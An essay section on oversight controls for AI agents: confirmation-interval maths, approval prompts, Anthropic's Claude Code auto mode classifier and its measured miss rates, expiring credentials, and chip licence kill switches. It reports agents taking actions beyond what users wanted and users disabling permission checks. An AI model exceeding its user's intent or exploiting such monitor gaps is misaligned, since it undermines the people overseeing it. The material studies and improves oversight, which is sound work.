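Frequent confirmations take up people's time, while infrequent ones let faults run for longer. Let *T* be the hours between confirmations, *c* the cost of each one, *m* the number of harmful faults per hour and *h* the damage a fault does per hour until the next confirmation. (These letters have new meanings here.) A fault starts halfway through an interval on average, so it does *hT*/2 of damage. The total cost per hour is

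*c*/*T* + *m* × *h* × *T*/2

The first term falls as *T* grows and the second rises. Setting the slope to zero gives −*c*/*T*² + *mh*/2 = 0, so the cost is lowest at

*T* = √(2*c*/(*mh*))

If each confirmation costs $1, faults occur once per 1,000 hours and a fault does $600 of damage an hour, the best interval between confirmations is about 1 hour 50 minutes. The table keeps the first two figures and varies the damage.

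| Damage from a fault | Best interval | Total cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| $10 a minute | 1 hour 50 minutes | $1.10 |
| $1,000 a minute | 11 minutes | $11 |
| $10,000 a minute | 3.5 minutes | $35 |
| $10 million a minute, as at Knight Capital | 6.6 seconds | $1,095 |

A fault that does 100 times as much damage calls for confirmations only ten times as often. Doubling or halving the best interval between confirmations raises the total cost by just 25%, so the interval doesn't need to be exact. But nobody can usefully confirm anything every 6.6 seconds, so very fast failures need an automatic limit.

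People will sometimes miss a confirmation while the agent is working properly. If that happens 2% of the time and each needless halt costs $400, the expected cost of each confirmation rises by $8. The best interval in the first row then increases to about five and a half hours.

These controls assume that people look before they confirm, and that assumption is the most likely to fail first. A railway device is still somewhat useful when the driver presses the button without looking, because the press at least suggests that the driver is conscious. Someone supervising an AI agent may be wide awake and still not know what it is doing.

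### Approval prompts

An approval prompt makes an agent wait for a person's approval before it takes a particular action. As with a dead-man switch, the agent does nothing if nobody answers, but the person has to respond before each such action instead of at set time intervals.

Genkit's *Agent interrupts*, a guide to a toolkit for building agents, describes how a tool halts and sends its request to the user, who can approve it, reject it or supply missing information. The program checks the reply against its record of the conversation before resuming, so that a forged reply can't substitute a different command. Strands Agents, another toolkit, can save the request so that the user can answer in a later session. It can pause one action or a whole batch, but if it pauses only one, other actions running at the same time continue.

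A prompt like this would have helped Summer Yue, because the program would have made the agent wait even if the agent had lost her instruction.

#### What happens after fifty prompts

Anthropic's 2026 engineering account *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's approval prompts and that many stopped paying close attention. By August, the approval rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

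A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if 97% of requests are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of requests. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had no code of their own at risk, so real users may be more careful. But about 62% of real users had at some point turned off permission checks or the prompts for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. These settings bypass a control, as the flag sticks did in Sydney, though Anthropic supplies them as features.

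If each confirmation catches a share *d* of the faults present, the average fault lasts for *T* × (1/*d* − 1/2) instead of *T*/2. At the testers' rate of 13.6%, faults last almost 14 times as long for the same *T*. In the first row of the table, the best interval then falls from 1 hour 50 minutes to about 30 minutes, and the total cost rises from $1.10 an hour to $4.06.

If *d* then falls to 5%, the formula gives an interval of 18 minutes between prompts. That could make matters worse, because more prompts seem to have worn down people's attention in the first place. The calculation also overestimates the reviewers, because it treats each look as independent, and someone who has approved a fault once may well approve it again.

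#### What Anthropic changed

In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, checks actions in place of the user. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. Reading files and editing files within the project don't need a check. A fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reconsiders what the first flagged. A separate probe scans incoming text for hidden instructions and warns the agent about them.

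In the engineering account, the two stages together blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, compared with 8.5% for the fast stage alone. They missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. When they missed one, the classifier had usually identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

In the later test, the classifier blocked 89% of the planted commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers caught six that it missed. Requiring both to approve would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%, while keeping every prompt.

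Anthropic also graded real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer, but it recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

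Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. It reverses the default again, because the agent's actions now go ahead unless they are blocked. A blocked agent can look for a safer route, but after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program stops it and asks the user, or ends the run if no user is present. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent would reach 20 mistaken blocks after about 5,000 actions on average, so a very long run could end even though nothing was wrong.

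#### Fewer and harder questions

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Part of the gap must come from disagreements about how to do the work rather than concerns about danger. Still, people evidently read the plans, which give them enough context to see what the agent intends.

Suppose a careful review costs $5 instead of $1 and catches 90% of faults. The best interval in the first row of the table is then about 3 hours 40 minutes, and the total cost is $2.71 an hour, a third less than asking every half hour and getting a reflexive click. The program could make reflexive clicking harder by asking, for example, how many emails the agent is about to delete. This is roughly what the accident investigators wanted from a cognitive alerter.

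### Credentials and runs that expire

A time-limited run ends after a set number of minutes or actions unless somebody extends it. Access through an expiring credential, such as the key to an email account, also ends unless somebody renews it. Both controls work even if the agent doesn't cooperate or a stop signal can't reach it. If an agent does $600 of damage an hour through an account, a two-hour credential limits that damage to $1,200, even if the agent has moved to a server that nobody knows about.

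Expiry also limits the harm from forgotten scheduled tasks, such as the purchasing agent's morning check. If the agent's credentials had expired overnight, the timer would still have started the agent, but the agent couldn't have ordered anything.

The weak point is renewal, which programs commonly automate because people don't want to log in every hour. With automatic renewal, expiry still limits how long a stolen copy of the key works, but renewal no longer shows that a person wants the agent to continue. The horn at Hoxie had the same flaw. Somebody outside the agent's program has to approve each renewal, and the agent must not hold the key that grants it.

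An expiry can also interrupt a payment halfway through, so the program should begin its wind-down before the deadline.

### Chips that need renewed permission

Some researchers want to build the same principle into the processors that train and run AI models. In CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed managing national security risks with mechanisms on the chips themselves, because they considered export controls alone inadequate. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) described a version in firmware, the low-level software on a chip, and estimated that some existing chips could support it within a year.

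Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, goes further and puts thousands of small security circuits in each chip. A dead-man design is necessary, Petrie argues, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown location. Each circuit works as follows:

1. It starts with a usage allowance of zero when the chip powers on.
2. It generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorises the chip's use.
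3. The authoriser signs the number with a secret key and returns it as a licence.
4. The circuit checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which each operation then reduces by one.
5. If the allowance reaches zero, the circuit stops performing some essential function, such as addition or routing data.

Each licence is tied to a new random number, so it can't be reused. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the chip. Petrie estimates that 10,000 of these circuits would take up about 0.5% of the area of a leading AI chip.

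These designs are still proposals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes enforcement inside the chip as largely theoretical, whereas cloud companies can already suspend a customer's access. Letting a chip licence expire is also a poor way to stop one misbehaving agent, because the licence covers all the chip's work and may take days to run out.

#### Outages

If the licensing service fails, healthy chips will eventually stop. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or physically transported storage devices as a backup. Renewing early also helps. If chips with seven-day licences renew only at expiry, and the expiry dates are evenly spread, a two-day outage halts about 29% of them. If they renew every day, each always has at least six days left, so the outage halts none. But an authority that wanted to stop the chips would then have to wait six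 or seven days.

A power cut resets the allowance to zero, so a data centre that lost power for a minute would need new licences for all its chips before it could resume work. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would stop permanently, so Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places.

NVIDIA's objection is broader. Reber points out in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that the company's processors are also in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems. NVIDIA calls a kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. The company has a commercial interest in selling chips without restrictions, but a hospital would reasonably worry about a scanner that needed a regulator's permission to work. Petrie's proposal is for AI accelerators, and a rule could exempt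 medical equipment, though that would be harder if the same chip served both markets.

#### The power to withhold a licence

Whoever renews the licences can halt the chips by doing nothing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents this as an advantage, a "controllable pause button" that lets governments or international bodies stop AI development after the chips have left the factory. The same power would let them shut down chips used by a critic, a rival or a foreign hospital. Petrie treats the question of who should authorise the chips as out of scope, but mentions domestic regulators and countries in an international agreement as possibilities.

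When the US government wanted foreign users cut off from two Anthropic models in June 2026, it had to issue an order, which the company could dispute in public. Perez recounts that Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A licensing authority could get the same result without an order, by refusing to renew a licence. The rules should therefore treat a refusal to renew as a formal decision, with reasons, a deadline and a right of appeal.

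Splitting the power to renew the chips' licences helps if no single holder can block a renewal. Suppose five countries share it, and each has a 2% chance of refusing for a bad reason in a given week. If all five must sign, the chips lose their licences in nearly 10% of weeks. If any three are enough, that falls below 0.01%, and a thief would still need three keys to forge a licence. This works only if the countries decide independently, which allies may not do.

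### Where a default stop suits an agent

A default stop suits an agent that can halt safely, unlike the train at Lac-Mégantic, and has somebody nearby to check its work. An agent that sends payments during office hours is a good candidate, because confirming takes somebody a minute and a missed confirmation delays a few invoices, while an undetected fault could be expensive.

Overnight work is harder to confirm because nobody wants to be woken up. If each confirmation costs the person $50 instead of $1, the best interval between confirmations is almost 13 hours for an agent that could do $10 of damage a minute, so it should run until morning. For an agent that could do $1,000 of damage a minute, the interval is about 77 minutes, which would mean waking somebody about six times a night.

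It is usually better to limit the damage the agent can do at night. If removing its access to payments and deletions reduces the possible damage from $1,000 a minute to $10 a minute, the agent can work until morning without a confirmation. Anthropic describes a similar arrangement at Nuro, a company whose research agents run overnight in auto mode, without waiting for approval of each step, and return finished code for engineers to review in the morning.

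A default stop is a bad choice for a service that people depend on around the clock. Suppose an agent arranges transport for dialysis patients and needs a confirmation from staff every 1 hour 50 minutes, or about 4,800 times a year. If staff miss 1 in 200, the service will halt needlessly about 24 times a year, and patients may miss treatment. Alerting a second person when the first doesn't respond would reduce that to about once in eight years, if the second person is equally reliable and the two don't miss alerts for the same reason.

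The agent could also lose its powers in stages, much as a vigilance device gives warnings before it brakes. After one missed confirmation, it could stop changing existing bookings but keep sending drivers to patients already on the list. After two, it could pass the list to a human dispatcher. It should stop completely only once the dispatcher has taken over.
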